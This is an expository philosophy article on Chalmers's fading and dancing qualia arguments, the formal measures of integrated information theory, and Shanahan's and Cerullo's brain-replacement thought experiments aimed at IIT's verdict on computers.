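# Replacing neurons with silicon: the fading qualia argument against integrated information theory

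## Neurons, chips and what integrated information theory measures

The fading qualia argument is a thought experiment about what would happen to a person's experience if silicon chips gradually replaced the neurons in their brain. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to its inputs exactly as the neuron did, then replaces the others one by one until none remain. The person therefore goes on talking, laughing and complaining of headaches just as before. Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has revised several times since. It appears to imply that, with at least some kinds of chip, the person's experience would disappear without any change in what they say or do.

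"Experience" and "consciousness" here both mean what it is like to be in a state, such as seeing red or having a headache, and "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience. A report is anything a subject says or does that others normally take to express experience, such as speaking a sentence or pressing a button. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, call report the laboratory gold standard for judging whether experience is present, but they also describe cases where it misleads. A sleepwalker may walk and speak though it is doubtful that she experiences anything, and a dreamer may have a vivid experience while lying still and silent. The replacement case is stranger than either because the subject is awake, alert and answering questions sensibly.

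### Functional organization

The surgeon preserves the brain's functional organization. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), gives the usual definition. A description of a system's functional organization lists its components, the possible states of each, the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and the rules that determine the outputs. It does not specify what the components are made of, so a brain and a silicon device could share a functional organization if the device divides into the right number of parts and those parts depend on one another in the right way.

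Any system has many such organizations, because it can be described more coarsely or more finely. At a very coarse grain, a brain is two hemispheres that influence each other. Chalmers chooses a grain fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and suggests that the level of individual neurons will probably do, though a coarser one might. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organization at this grain and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the second condition, a sleeping twin could count as an isomorph of a waking one. Chalmers argues that any isomorph of a conscious system has the same experiences as that system, a principle he calls organizational invariance.

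Input-output equivalence is a much weaker relation, requiring only that two systems produce the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens inside them. Tononi and Koch point out that for any network with feedback, a purely feed-forward network, in which signals never loop back, can approximate its outputs over a limited number of time steps. The feed-forward network will usually need many more units, and it is not an isomorph of the original.

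Systems can match more closely than that and still not be isomorphs. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, describe three small circuits, any of which could run a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. Each circuit has three on/off units and steps through a cycle of eight overall states, one per coin. But the units are wired differently in each circuit, so the rule that determines a unit's next state from the states of the others is also different. The three circuits are therefore not isomorphs at the grain of single units, even though they have the same inputs, outputs and order of overall states.

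### From experience to physical requirements

IIT starts from experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start from the brain or from behaviour. The theory's first claim, the "zeroth axiom", is that experience exists. Five further axioms state properties that its proponents say every conceivable experience must have. The proponents pair each axiom with a postulate, which is a requirement on any physical system that has the experience.

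| Property | Axiom, about experience | Postulate, about the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the one who has it | The system has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this specific experience | The system picks out a specific cause state and effect state |
| Integration | It is one whole | The system does so as a whole, beyond what separate parts could do |
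| Exclusion | It is definite, containing neither less nor more | One definite set of units does so |
| Composition | It has a structure of distinctions and relations | Subsets of the units have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

Albantakis and colleagues give the example of someone who wakes in a white room. That person sees the left and right halves of the room in a single experience (integration) and does not see the wall behind their head (exclusion). Only the axioms are supposed to be beyond doubt. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from the axioms to the postulates an "inference to a good explanation", and it rests on further assumptions, such as that a world exists independently of experience. So a reader could accept all five axioms and still reject everything the theory implies about computers.

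This theory uses "physical" in an unusually minimal sense. A thing exists physically if it has cause-effect power, which means that something can change its state and it can change the state of something. A transition probability matrix records this power in full. To build the matrix, one puts the units into each of their possible states in turn and records the probability of each next state. Three on/off units have eight possible states, so their matrix has eight rows and eight columns. Albantakis and colleagues add that intrinsic physical properties play no further role, so once the matrix is known, the analysis is the same whether the units are cells, transistors or water valves.

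### The loss across the weakest cut

The theory uses the matrix to compute system integrated information (φs) for any candidate set of units in its current state, treating everything outside the set as background. The calculation first finds the set's effect state, which is the next state that the current state indicates most strongly, and its cause state, which is the previous state it indicates most strongly. The score for a possible effect state is its probability given the current state, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to chance. This score is called intrinsic information and is measured in "ibits".

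The calculation then cuts the set into parts by replacing the signals on connections between them with random noise. A cut can sever the connections in one direction and leave those in the other intact. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) explain why in *System Integrated Information*, using the example of a unit that receives signals from the rest of a system but sends none back. Cutting its incoming connections would make a difference, which would suggest that the unit belongs to the whole. Cutting in the outgoing direction makes no difference, because there are no connections to sever, and this shows that the unit is not an integrated part of the system. Every feed-forward network has a φs of exactly zero for the same reason, since there is always some one-way cut that severs no connections.

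In the version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that appeared in a journal in 2023, the loss that a cut θ causes on the effect side is

$$\varphi_e(\theta)=P\,\Bigl|\log_2\frac{P}{P_\theta}\Bigr|_+$$

Here P is the probability of the effect state, given the current state, with all connections intact. Pθ is its probability after the cut, and the plus sign turns any negative value into zero. The loss on the cause side has the same form:

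$$\varphi_c(\theta)=R\,\Bigl|\log_2\frac{Q}{Q_\theta}\Bigr|_+$$

Q is the probability that the cause state leads to the current state, and Qθ is the same probability after the cut. The factor R in front is the probability, worked out backwards by Bayes' rule, that the current state came from that cause. A system needs both causes and effects within itself, so the smaller of the two losses counts:

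$$\varphi_s=\min\{\varphi_c(\theta'),\;\varphi_e(\theta')\}$$

The cut θ′ in this last formula is the system's weakest link, the cut with the lowest ratio of loss to the number of connections that could cross it. Without the division, the search would tend to pick cuts that separate a single unit from the rest, since these sever the fewest connections. The ratio is used only to choose the cut, and φs is the undivided loss from that cut.

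Marshall and colleagues use networks of four noisy units to show the effect of weak links. φs is 48.1% of the network's intrinsic information when the connections form a symmetrical ring, but only 21.2% when the units form two tightly connected pairs with weak links between them.

### Two units that copy each other

The smallest useful example has two on/off units, A and B. At each step, A takes on B's previous state and B takes on A's. If A is on and B is off, the next state is certain to be A off and B on. By chance, that state would have a probability of one quarter, so the intrinsic information is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼), or 2 ibits. There are three ways to cut the pair.

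| Connection replaced by noise | Probability of the effect state after the cut | Loss in ibits | Connections cut | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The cause side gives the same numbers. All three cuts tie at 1 ibit per connection, so φs depends on the tie rule. The rule in the 2023 article selects the tied cut with the largest undivided loss, which is the cut through both connections, so φs is 2 ibits. The opposite rule would have given 1 ibit, which is also positive. Albantakis and colleagues report 1.74 ibits for a slightly noisy ring of six copying units, which agrees with the article's rule, since a similar tie arises there and the smaller loss would have been half as large.

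Each unit scores zero alone because, with B held as background, A's next state does not depend on its present state, and the same is true of B with A as background. On IIT 4.0, if no overlapping set of units scores higher, the loop therefore counts as a whole, which neither unit does alone, and it has some minimal experience, strange as that sounds.

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) change this result in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*. They argue that a perfectly deterministic system, left to itself, has no alternatives open to it and so cannot make a difference to itself. They cap φs at a quantity called intrinsic differentiation, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the specified state. In the exact loop that probability is 1, so intrinsic differentiation is 0 and φs falls from 2 ibits to 0.

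Adding a little noise makes the revised score positive again. If each unit copies the other correctly nine times in ten, the effect state has a probability of 0.81. The 2023 formula then gives about 1.37 ibits and the revised one about 0.30. More noise does not always raise the score, since a completely random system specifies no state and also scores zero. For a single unit that tends to keep its own state, Mayner and colleagues find that φs peaks at 0.427 ibits, when the unit keeps its state about 74% of the time. Anyone who uses a perfectly reliable circuit as an example in this debate therefore has to say which version of the measure they mean.

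### Which set is conscious, and how much

Many overlapping sets of units can have a positive φs. The exclusion postulate admits only the set with the highest value, which is called a complex. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, a pair of units scores 0.17, one of the two scores 0.06 alone, and the pair plus a third unit scores 0.13. The theory counts only the pair as conscious, and it excludes the trio because the trio overlaps with the higher-scoring pair. Tononi and Koch apply the same rule to two people in conversation. The two brains together form a system, but each brain contains a far more integrated one, so there are two experiences and no third one for the pair.

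The competition also covers different levels of description. The units of a complex might be molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, and the theory uses whichever grain gives the highest φs. A larger unit qualifies only if its parts are more integrated together than any smaller system that could be built from them. This requirement matters for chips because a chip that behaves like one neuron may internally be a loose collection of circuits.

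Once a complex is found, the theory examines every subset of its units. A subset that has an irreducible cause and effect within the complex contributes a "distinction". Where the causes or effects of distinctions overlap on the same units in the same states, they form "relations". All of these together make up the cause-effect structure, also called a Φ-structure, and IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to such a structure. Its shape accounts for what the experience is like. Its total, the sum of the irreducibility values of all the distinctions and relations, is structured information, written Φ, and measures how much experience there is. (In texts from before IIT 4.0, including Tononi and Koch's, a single Φ both picks out the complex and measures its consciousness.)

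The two measures can diverge widely. The ring of six copying units has a φs of 1.74 ibits but a Φ of only 7.65, since each unit contributes one distinction and hardly any of these overlap. Albantakis and colleagues also analyse a densely cross-connected lattice of six units, which has 24 distinctions, more than 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747. Two of the three tollbooth circuits have the same φs of 2, but one has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and the other 3.64. The third has a φs of zero, because one of its units sends signals to the other two and receives none from them, and it splits into two small complexes. According to the theory, the three circuits therefore differ in what, and how much, they experience, although they do the same job and pass through the same sequence of overall states.

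All these numbers come from toy networks. The full calculation must check every candidate set of units, every way of cutting each set and every possible distinction, and repeat this at many grains. Albantakis and colleagues accept that this makes it infeasible for any realistic system. Claims about what the theory implies for a brain or a working computer are therefore extrapolated from small cases and general features of the wiring.

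### The verdict on computers

Tononi and Koch drew this conclusion about machines in 2014. They wrote that digital computers "would experience next to nothing", even if they behaved as people do and even if they ran faithful simulations of the human brain. For a machine that only matches human behaviour, the feed-forward case is enough to support this conclusion, since a feed-forward network could in principle behave like a person and would have no integrated information.

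A detailed simulation needs a different argument, because it reproduces the interactions among neurons as well as the behaviour. Tononi and Koch reply that the simulated neurons have no causal power of their own, just as a computer model of a giant star does not bend space-time around the machine that runs it. In their view, the hardware is what exists, so the analysis has to start from the transistors and how they affect one another. They were less certain about the result of that analysis than their headline claim suggests, writing that they "suspect" the machine would break down into many tiny complexes, because each element in a digital circuit connects to few others. Tononi and colleagues have since analysed a small example, a computer that simulates a system of four units, and found the fragmentation they expected.

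Under IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues still expect little or no experience in a machine that runs a superintelligent program, however human its behaviour, because it has "the wrong kind of physical architecture". Their objection is to the machine's layout. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe the theory as "substrate-agnostic" and limit the negative verdict to stored-program computers, the conventional machines that hold program and data in memory and process them through shared circuits. They leave open what the theory implies about quantum computers and about neuromorphic hardware, whose physical parts and connections are laid out like neurons and synapses. Since the 2025 revision, perfect determinism would also count against a machine, but silicon can be noisy, and deterministic machines can be made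 of other materials.

Under IIT, the effect of replacement on experience therefore depends on what the surgeon puts in. If each chip takes its neuron's place, with the same connections and response probabilities, the transition probability matrix at the level of whole cells stays the same, but each chip must also be integrated enough internally to count as a single unit. If the surgeon instead replaces the neurons with one conventional computer, the person may behave identically, but IIT's proponents say that this kind of causal structure supports almost no experience.

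## Chalmers's argument that experience survives replacement

Chalmers holds that what happens inside each chip makes no difference to experience, as long as the chip responds to its inputs as the neuron did. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he even allows the chip to use a look-up table, a stored list of the right output for each possible input. His argument is therefore about the surgeon who replaces neurons one by one and keeps their connections. He aims to show that the patient ends up with exactly the experiences she would have had without the operation.

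Chalmers wanted an argument because the debate had stalled, with each side relying on intuition. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organized like a brain, with each person acting as one neuron, and thought it absurd that such a crowd would have experiences of its own. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about water pipes. Chalmers answers that experience arises from a hundred billion neurons, which seem just as unlikely to produce it.

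Chalmers also argues from simplicity. As far as anyone can tell from their own case, experience accompanies a certain kind of functional organization, so the simplest law is that this organization is sufficient for experience. Requiring the parts to be living cells as well would be like adding an exception for gold to Newton's third law. Chalmers calls this argument tentative. It is weaker against IIT than against a bare preference for biology, because IIT's proponents try to derive their extra condition from the theory's axioms.

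Chalmers credits several earlier writers with replacement scenarios. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used one against Searle. He took Searle's view to imply that a person whose brain cells were replaced by chips would keep speaking but stop meaning anything by the words. Savitt in 1982 and Cuda in 1985 developed arguments close to Chalmers's, and Searle published a version with a much darker ending in 1992.

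### The series from the person to Robot

Suppose organizational invariance is false because silicon cannot support experience. Then a conscious person could have a silicon isomorph that experiences nothing. Chalmers calls this isomorph Robot, and he calls the general possibility of isomorphs without experience "absent qualia."

A series of small steps leads from the person to a copy of Robot. The first chip needs transducers to convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and effectors to convert its digital output back. Once the surgeon has replaced a neighbouring neuron, a digital link can connect the two chips directly. As the silicon region grows, biological signalling remains only outside it and along its border. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to play a part in the processing, the surgeon replaces them as well.

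The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon isomorph of a conscious person, has no experience.
2. A series of systems connects the person to Robot. Each has one more chip than the last, and all of them share the person's functional organization.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes in a single step, having been rich until then, or fades through weaker and weaker stages.
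4. Sudden loss is very implausible, because it would require a kind of discontinuity that no known law of nature contains.
5. Fading is very implausible, because it would require a rational and attentive being to be wrong about almost everything it experiences.
6. It is therefore very implausible that Robot has no experience.

Speaks (2018) reduces the argument to two premises in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a handout for a philosophy course: if absent qualia are possible, then fading qualia are possible, and fading qualia are not possible. This version is easier to remember, but its first premise holds only for someone who has already ruled out sudden loss.

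### Why experience would not vanish at one neuron

If the loss were sudden, replacing a single neuron would take the patient from experiencing a full and vivid scene to experiencing nothing. Chalmers objects that any such point would be arbitrary, with no more reason to come when half the brain is silicon than when a quarter is. The surgeon could also replace each neuron a few molecules at a time, and then changing a few molecules would eliminate a whole field of experience.

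His stronger objection is that in every fundamental law known so far, a magnitude that depends on a continuous one varies continuously with it. This holds even in nonlinear systems, where a tiny change in one quantity can produce a huge change in another, because the second quantity still passes through the values in between. If a patient's experience changed in this way, it would be faded for some stretch of the replacement, however short.

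In the 1995 paper, Chalmers adds that a surgeon could switch back and forth between the crucial neuron and its chip, making a field of experience blink on and off. He finds this bizarre, but it is the weakest of his reasons. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that ordinary experience may come in discrete frames with gaps between them, a hypothesis with some experimental support. People would not notice the gaps, because they would have no experience during them.

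### Joe at the basketball game

The remaining possibility is that experience fades. Chalmers asks what it would be like to be the patient about halfway through the series, whom he calls Joe. Joe is at a basketball game, among shouting fans, watching players in red and yellow uniforms. The original person would see brilliant colours, hear a roar and have a throbbing headache, but Joe sees a tepid pink and a murky brown, hears a distant rumble and feels only a slight twinge. He also sees a single pink where the original person would see several shades of red. Some loss of this kind must come before the end of the series, because otherwise experience would vanish suddenly.

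Yet Joe has the original person's functional organization, so he exclaims over the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. If a belief is defined by its role in thinking and behaviour, he also believes what he says. He is wrong about nearly everything he experiences, and he cannot correct these mistakes however carefully he attends to his experience.

Joe would still be wrong about his experience even if the meaning of his words had changed, since he insists that two shades look different to him when they look the same. Chalmers grants that a change in meaning could explain away part of the error, because Joe would speak truly about his "red experience" if the phrase now referred to the pink kind.

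Robot makes the same false statements, but Chalmers finds these easier to accept because Robot has no conscious subject who could be mistaken. Joe is conscious and reasons as well as anyone. In the cases we know, such beings judge their own experience fairly well when they are not distracted. Experience fades in ordinary life, as when people fall asleep, but their functioning changes too, and a drowsy person does not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Dogs experience colour less richly than people do, and they are also worse at telling colours apart. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but Chalmers sets them aside because their capacity to form beliefs is damaged and Joe's is not.

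So Chalmers needs to claim only that a rational being with undamaged faculties could not be as wrong about its own experience as Joe would be. This is weaker than claiming that introspection is infallible.

### Searle's silent patient

In Searle's version of the story, experience fades without the patient making any such mistake. As the chips go in, he notices that his field of experience is shrinking. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice, out of his control, say that he sees a red object. His beliefs about his experience are true, but they no longer influence his behaviour.

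Chalmers replies that no part of the patient could hold these beliefs. Unless beliefs belong to a non-physical mind, a new belief requires some difference in how the system works, either in its behaviour or inside it. The set-up excludes any such difference. The remaining neurons are in the same states they would have been in without the operation. In those states they would have helped to support the thought that this was a nice basketball game, so they cannot now be supporting panic. The chips cannot support it either, since by assumption silicon adds nothing to the mind. Chalmers thinks it might just be plausible that a change of material could turn a few experiences from red to blue, but far less plausible that it could produce the belief "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!"

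If Chalmers is right in this reply, anyone who accepts fading, including proponents of IIT, must also accept that a patient whose experience dwindled would be content and mistaken about her own experience, rather than aware of the loss and unable to report it.

Searle also suggests that the chips might slowly paralyse the patient. Such chips would not preserve her functional organization, so the case has no bearing on Chalmers's argument.

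### Slippery slopes, missing technology and look-up tables

Chalmers denies that his argument is a version of the sorites, the ancient puzzle of the heap. In that puzzle, a million grains of sand make a heap, and a heap minus one grain is still a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. The matching argument about brains would say that a conscious system always stays conscious when one chip replaces one neuron, so Robot must be conscious. Chalmers accepts that there may be a continuum of cases and, as Mogensen notes, he seems to allow that one small step could take a very faint experience to none. He rejects a step from rich experience to none, and he has separate reasons for rejecting patients like Joe. Critics can still raise a different objection, that it might be vague which patients are conscious.

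Other critics doubt that anyone could build the chips. Chalmers thinks a merely technological obstacle is irrelevant, because the question is what such patients would experience if they existed. But neurons may do something that no computation can reproduce. Silicon isomorphs would then be impossible, and organizational invariance would not apply to silicon. Mogensen makes the same point when he describes the principle as a conditional claim that concerns only those isomorphs that the laws of nature permit. This defence keeps the principle true but makes it less interesting, since we could learn nothing about machines from it if there were no silicon isomorphs to apply it to.

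A subtler worry is that mixed brains might be impossible even if all-neuron and all-silicon brains are both possible. A mixed brain may not have room, for example, for the store of chemicals a chip needs to signal to neighboring neurons. Chalmers replies that the store can be tiny, since the patients need to match for only a few seconds, and that one could imagine the whole system enlarged. Gradual replacement will presumably be possible between some systems anyway, and it would be odd if the principle held only for those.

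The objection that matters most for IIT is that the argument proves too much. If small steps can carry experience from a brain to an isomorph, perhaps they can also carry it to anything that behaves like a person. One such system, which Block described, is a giant look-up table that stores an output for every pattern of inputs, and it is hard to believe that a table is conscious. Chalmers answers that the table works by a quite different mechanism and so need not share the person's judgments, just as a perfect actor need not believe their lines. The systems between the brain and the table would therefore not have to be wrong about their experience as Joe is. Nor is there any obvious way to get from one to the other by small steps while the behaviour stays the same. (A look-up table inside a single chip is harmless, because the pattern of dependencies among the chips survives.)

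Chalmers's argument therefore does not support the claim that a feed-forward network would be conscious if it matched a person's behaviour, so he need not disagree with Tononi and Koch on this point.

### From many components to one clerk

The disagreement with IIT is sharper over a further series of replacements, which produces stranger isomorphs. The surgeon replaces each neuron with a tiny person who does the neuron's job. One person then takes over the work of two, keeping a written record of each component's state, and the merging continues until a single clerk does everything. Chalmers concludes that if the causal organization survives, even if only among marks on paper, the system probably still has experiences. In his view, the clerk does not have these experiences and only helps carry out the process.

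The end of this series looks a lot like a stored-program computer, with the written records as its memory and the clerk in place of its shared circuits. If the organization survives as clerks take over each other's work, the argument covers the brain simulations that IIT's proponents say would experience next to nothing. But they can deny that it survives, because in their view simulated neurons have no causal power of their own. The system would then have lost the relevant structure at some point as the clerks merged. The replacement argument cannot settle this by itself, because it depends on the assumption that the organization stays the same at every step.

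### Switching between two circuits

If the fading argument works, it shows that Robot has experiences, but not that they are the same as the person's. Robot might see blue where the person sees red, a possibility philosophers call inverted qualia. A gradual series does not rule this out, because the patients in the middle might see intermediate colours and still be right about how intense their experiences were and which of them differed. Chalmers therefore changes the operation.

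He first divides the series into tenths. Ten unnoticeable differences can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so two systems in the series must differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, suppose one is the original person, who sees red, and the other, called Bill, sees blue. They differ only in that Bill has a silicon circuit where the person has a neural one.

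The surgeon installs a copy of Bill's circuit in the person's head as a backup, with a switch that selects which circuit acts on the rest of the brain. While the neural circuit is in control, the person looks at an apple and sees red. When the surgeon flips the switch, the person becomes physically the same as Bill, apart from an idle neural circuit, and so sees blue. If the surgeon flips it back and forth, the apple's apparent colour alternates between red and blue. But the two circuits are isomorphic, so the person does not notice. The person does not start in surprise or lose concentration, even while staring at the apple and thinking about its colour.

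Chalmers finds this even less credible than Joe's case, because it would mean a rational person paying full attention to their experience could fail to notice a large change in it. He adds that if a difference in material alone could have this effect, ordinary molecular changes in the brain might be making our own qualia dance right now.

This argument covers the character of experience as well as its presence. It works against absent qualia because the surgeon can choose two systems on the way to Robot and switch between them, making experience alternate between vivid and faint. In 1996 Chalmers thought it more convincing than the fading argument, even against absent qualia. He wrote that an opponent might accept that Joe is possible, but that dancing qualia were "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" because the change is so immediate and striking. Mogensen, citing a footnote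 that Chalmers published in 2010, reports that Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger.

Chalmers had already conceded in 1996 that the dancing argument leaves more loopholes:

- **Speed and history.** The surgeon cannot splice in a circuit that runs much faster than the rest of the brain, or give the patient a different past. The argument therefore does not exclude the possibility that these affect experience.
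- **Small differences.** Two shades of dark red may be so close that ten unnoticeable steps do connect them, and an isomorph could then differ from the person by that much. Larger steps would shrink this loophole, but if the switch controlled half the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare.
- **Unattended experience.** Colours at the edge of vision might change without the person noticing.

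Chalmers replies that each loophole leads to an arbitrary position. It would be strange, for example, if the laws of nature allowed tiny inversions but not large ones.

The philosopher Terry Horgan suggested a different objection. A surgeon could rewire the brain so that blue inputs produced the central activity that red ones used to produce, and then rewire the outputs so that behaviour stayed the same. The patient's experience would almost certainly change, so perhaps dancing qualia are not so absurd. Chalmers replies that this operation preserves only behaviour. The central part of the brain would be in a new state, which could support new beliefs. He imagines that the patient would notice the change and feel as if a puppeteer had taken over.

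Chalmers remarks that someone could in principle install the switch in his own head, but that there would be no point, because he would certainly report a constant red. Chalmers thinks this report would still be hard to dispute as evidence. It is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the circuits are isomorphic, so the report would be the same whether or not the experience was dancing.

### Natural possibility and the cost of disagreement

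Both arguments concern what can happen under the actual laws of nature. It is logically possible for a plate to fly upwards when someone lets go of it, but gravity prevents this. Chalmers thinks absent qualia are impossible in the same sense, and he accepts that the descriptions of Joe and of the dancing apple contain no contradiction. The arguments start from the empirical fact that certain brains have experiences, so they could not establish a purely logical link between organization and experience. Chalmers calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism. On this view, the right organization guarantees experience by a law of nature, though the two need not be the same thing.

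This is enough to conflict with IIT wherever the theory denies experience to a functional isomorph of a conscious person. The conflict is about plausibility, since Chalmers does not claim to have a proof. If premise 3 is correct, absent qualia can be no more probable than sudden loss and fading combined. Someone who gives sudden loss a 2% chance and fading an 8% chance can give absent qualia at most 10%. Conversely, someone who is 60% confident in a theory that implies absent qualia must give sudden loss and fading a combined chance of at least 60%.

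Chalmers thinks an opponent's only tenable reply is to accept one of these two consequences. He finds the resulting position unattractive but says that, unlike the other objections, it is "not obviously wrong".

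## How critics turned the argument on integrated information theory

Chalmers published his arguments almost a decade before IIT appeared, and he aimed them at people who thought silicon could not support experience. IIT's proponents object instead to the layout of conventional computers, so using the replacement argument against them requires a replacement procedure that ends in such a computer. Shanahan designed one in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and Cerullo designed another in *The Problem with Phi* (2015). Moon and Pae then argued in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) that IIT's proponents have no good reply.

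### Moving the brain into an external computer

Shanahan tests Tononi and Koch's claim that a neuron-by-neuron computer simulation of a brain would experience next to nothing. He begins by imagining an ordinary replacement, in which an injection carries tens of billions of microscopic robots, or nanobots, into the brain. A team of them gathers at each neuron, records how it responds to signals, maps its connections, and then takes over its job.

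This operation would not test the claim, because a proponent of IIT could say that the patient may well remain conscious. IIT's proponents attribute the brain's high integration largely to its physical feedback connections, and the operation keeps those connections while replacing each cell with a team of nanobots.

Shanahan therefore limits the nanobots to relaying signals. They digitize the signals that reach a neuron and send them to an external computer, which calculates the neuron's response in software and sends it back for the nanobots to pass on. Once two connected neurons have both moved into software, the computer also simulates the fibres and synapses between them, so signals between the two no longer travel through the head. This removes the brain's physical feedback loops and gradually makes the nanobots redundant.

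Shanahan assumes that, under IIT, experience would fade gradually as neurons are replaced. That is open to question, but his argument needs only the endpoint, which is the machine Tononi and Koch had in mind. Their own description also makes it hard to object that the brain's functioning has changed, since they say such a simulation faithfully replicates all the relevant functional roles within the brain.

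### Twin Tononi

The patient in the story is Tononi, who does not know about the operation. The operation produces "Twin Tononi", who behaves exactly as Tononi would have. He still defends IIT, rejects functionalism and insists that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his head. His biological neurons are inactive, and a digital simulation produces everything he says and does.

Shanahan gives Twin Tononi three options. He can refuse to believe the scan, stop claiming to be conscious, or withdraw his objection to functionalism. Refusing to believe the scan would reflect badly on him, because it is accurate. He is very unlikely to stop claiming to be conscious, because Tononi and Koch wrote that being conscious "is the one fact I am absolutely certain of", and whatever led Tononi to write this has a functional counterpart in his twin. So Twin Tononi withdraws his objection, and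 the real Tononi and Koch have to tell him that he is wrong about his own consciousness.

The last option is broader than Shanahan suggests. A twin who accepts the scan and is sure that he is conscious has to reject IIT's conclusion about simulated brains, but he does not have to become a functionalist. He could look for a different physical measure on which his computer scores well.

Twin Tononi's conversion is also doubtful evidence about his experience. In the story, he would convert whether or not he was conscious, so a bystander who watches him renounce IIT learns nothing about whether he is. Shanahan makes a similar point himself when he imagines asking the real Tononi how he knows that he is not a simulation. Tononi would probably answer that he is conscious and that, according to IIT, simulations are not, but his twin would have given the same answer before seeing the scan.

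The story does suggest that Tononi is surer of his own consciousness than of IIT, because he would give up the theory if the two conflicted. That is hardly a problem for him, since he wrote that everything apart from his own consciousness is conjecture. A physicist can likewise believe a law of nature and still be ready to abandon it if he saw it broken. Twin Tononi's discovery would refute IIT for him if he really were conscious, but no one has made such a discovery.

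Shanahan also argues that Φ plays no part in what Tononi or his twin says about his own experience, so the real Tononi has no better grounds for his certainty than his twin. Shanahan concedes that functionalism has much the same difficulty.

Shanahan does not think that "I am conscious" needs evidence. He compares it to a magician stepping out of a box and shouting "Ta da!" He thinks people will find out whether to treat a human-level machine as conscious by living with it, and that a theory should describe when we ascribe consciousness to things. Read this way, the story of Twin Tononi explores how we would respond to him. But Tononi and Koch think that experience is present or absent regardless of how anyone responds. They could agree that everybody would treat Twin Tononi as conscious and still maintain that this would be a mistake.

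### Torture, and an offer of $10,000

Shanahan then makes the operation reversible. A switch turns off the digital neurons, updates the synapses of the biological ones to match whatever the digital versions have learned, and turns the biological ones back on. Someone tortures Twin Tononi, the digital version of Tononi, without telling him that he is a simulation, and then the switch restores Tononi's biological brain. If IIT is right, the twin felt nothing while he screamed and begged for mercy, yet the restored Tononi, who is conscious on anybody's view, remembers being in agony.

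When he hears what happened, Tononi can keep his theory by saying that he was never in pain and that his memory is deceiving him. He can still complain, because the memory itself is horrible. Shanahan finds it implausible that anyone would dismiss a memory of torture as false to defend a position on functionalism, but he lets the reply stand.

He is right to do so. The switch copies the synaptic changes into the biological brain, so Tononi would have the same memory whether or not anyone had suffered while it formed. But the case does make IIT harder to accept in one respect. The person who is now wrong about his own past is conscious and has an ordinary biological brain, whereas a proponent could dismiss Twin Tononi's beliefs about himself as the output of an unconscious simulation.

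In the final step of his argument, Shanahan offers Tononi $10,000 to go through it all again, but this time someone will erase the memory of the torture from the digital brain before switching back. According to IIT, Tononi will feel no pain, and he will have no unpleasant memory afterwards, so he should readily accept. Shanahan suggests that no one would, however committed to IIT or in need of money.

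Even if he is right about that, a refusal would show only that the person has some doubt about IIT, and the doubt could be tiny. Someone might want $10 million to undergo the torture if they were certain to feel it and then forget it. If they are 99% sure that a simulated brain feels nothing, the remaining 1% chance of agony is as bad for them as losing $100,000, which is ten times what Shanahan is offering. They should accept only if they think the chance of feeling pain is below 0.1%, so they could refuse the money while being 99.8% confident in IIT's verdict.

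A better test would vary the price. Tononi and Koch mention that experimenters sometimes have people place bets to measure how confident they are in their judgments, and Shanahan's offer could work the same way. The person with 1% doubt should accept any sum above $100,000, while someone who is sure that simulations suffer should hold out for the full $10 million. If IIT's adherents also held out for $10 million, one might suspect that they do not believe their own theory.

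Even then, adherents of IIT could have other reasons. Twin Tononi bleeds, so the real Tononi gets back an injured body, and many people would refuse to let someone torture their body even under a perfect anaesthetic. More importantly, the price that adherents demand can show how much they trust IIT, but it doesn't affect what simulated brains would feel.

### A radio link and a feed-forward program

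Cerullo's version is much shorter and comes in the middle of a broader attack on IIT. His nanobots only deliver the neurons' outputs. A stored-program computer does the calculations with a feed-forward algorithm and sends the nanobots instructions by radio. Cerullo says that, according to IIT, the resulting hybrid of neurons and nanobots has zero Φ, so the subject's qualia would fade. In the dancing version, the nanobots leave the neurons in place and switch those neurons on and off.

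This looks like Shanahan's set-up with an extra condition, but the condition is a problem because IIT gives a zero score to feed-forward hardware, and a feed-forward program can run on hardware that is full of loops. Marshall and colleagues report that the small simulating computer Tononi and colleagues analysed has 117 units and, as a whole, a φs of zero, as Cerullo would expect. But it contains 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less, and IIT counts each of them as minimally conscious. This makes little difference to the patient, since none of the 24 would have an experience remotely like hers, but it is wrong to describe the hardware as having "zero Φ".

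It is also unclear what the feed-forward algorithm is supposed to calculate. If it calculates each neuron's response separately, that response travels by radio to the next neuron and eventually comes back to affect the first one, so the brain's loops survive and the zero score for feed-forward networks does not apply. If it calculates the behaviour of the whole brain in a single pass, it removes the loops but also the brain's functional organization, and Chalmers never claimed that such a system would be conscious. Cerullo would do better to drop the feed-forward condition and rely on an ordinary simulation, as Shanahan does.

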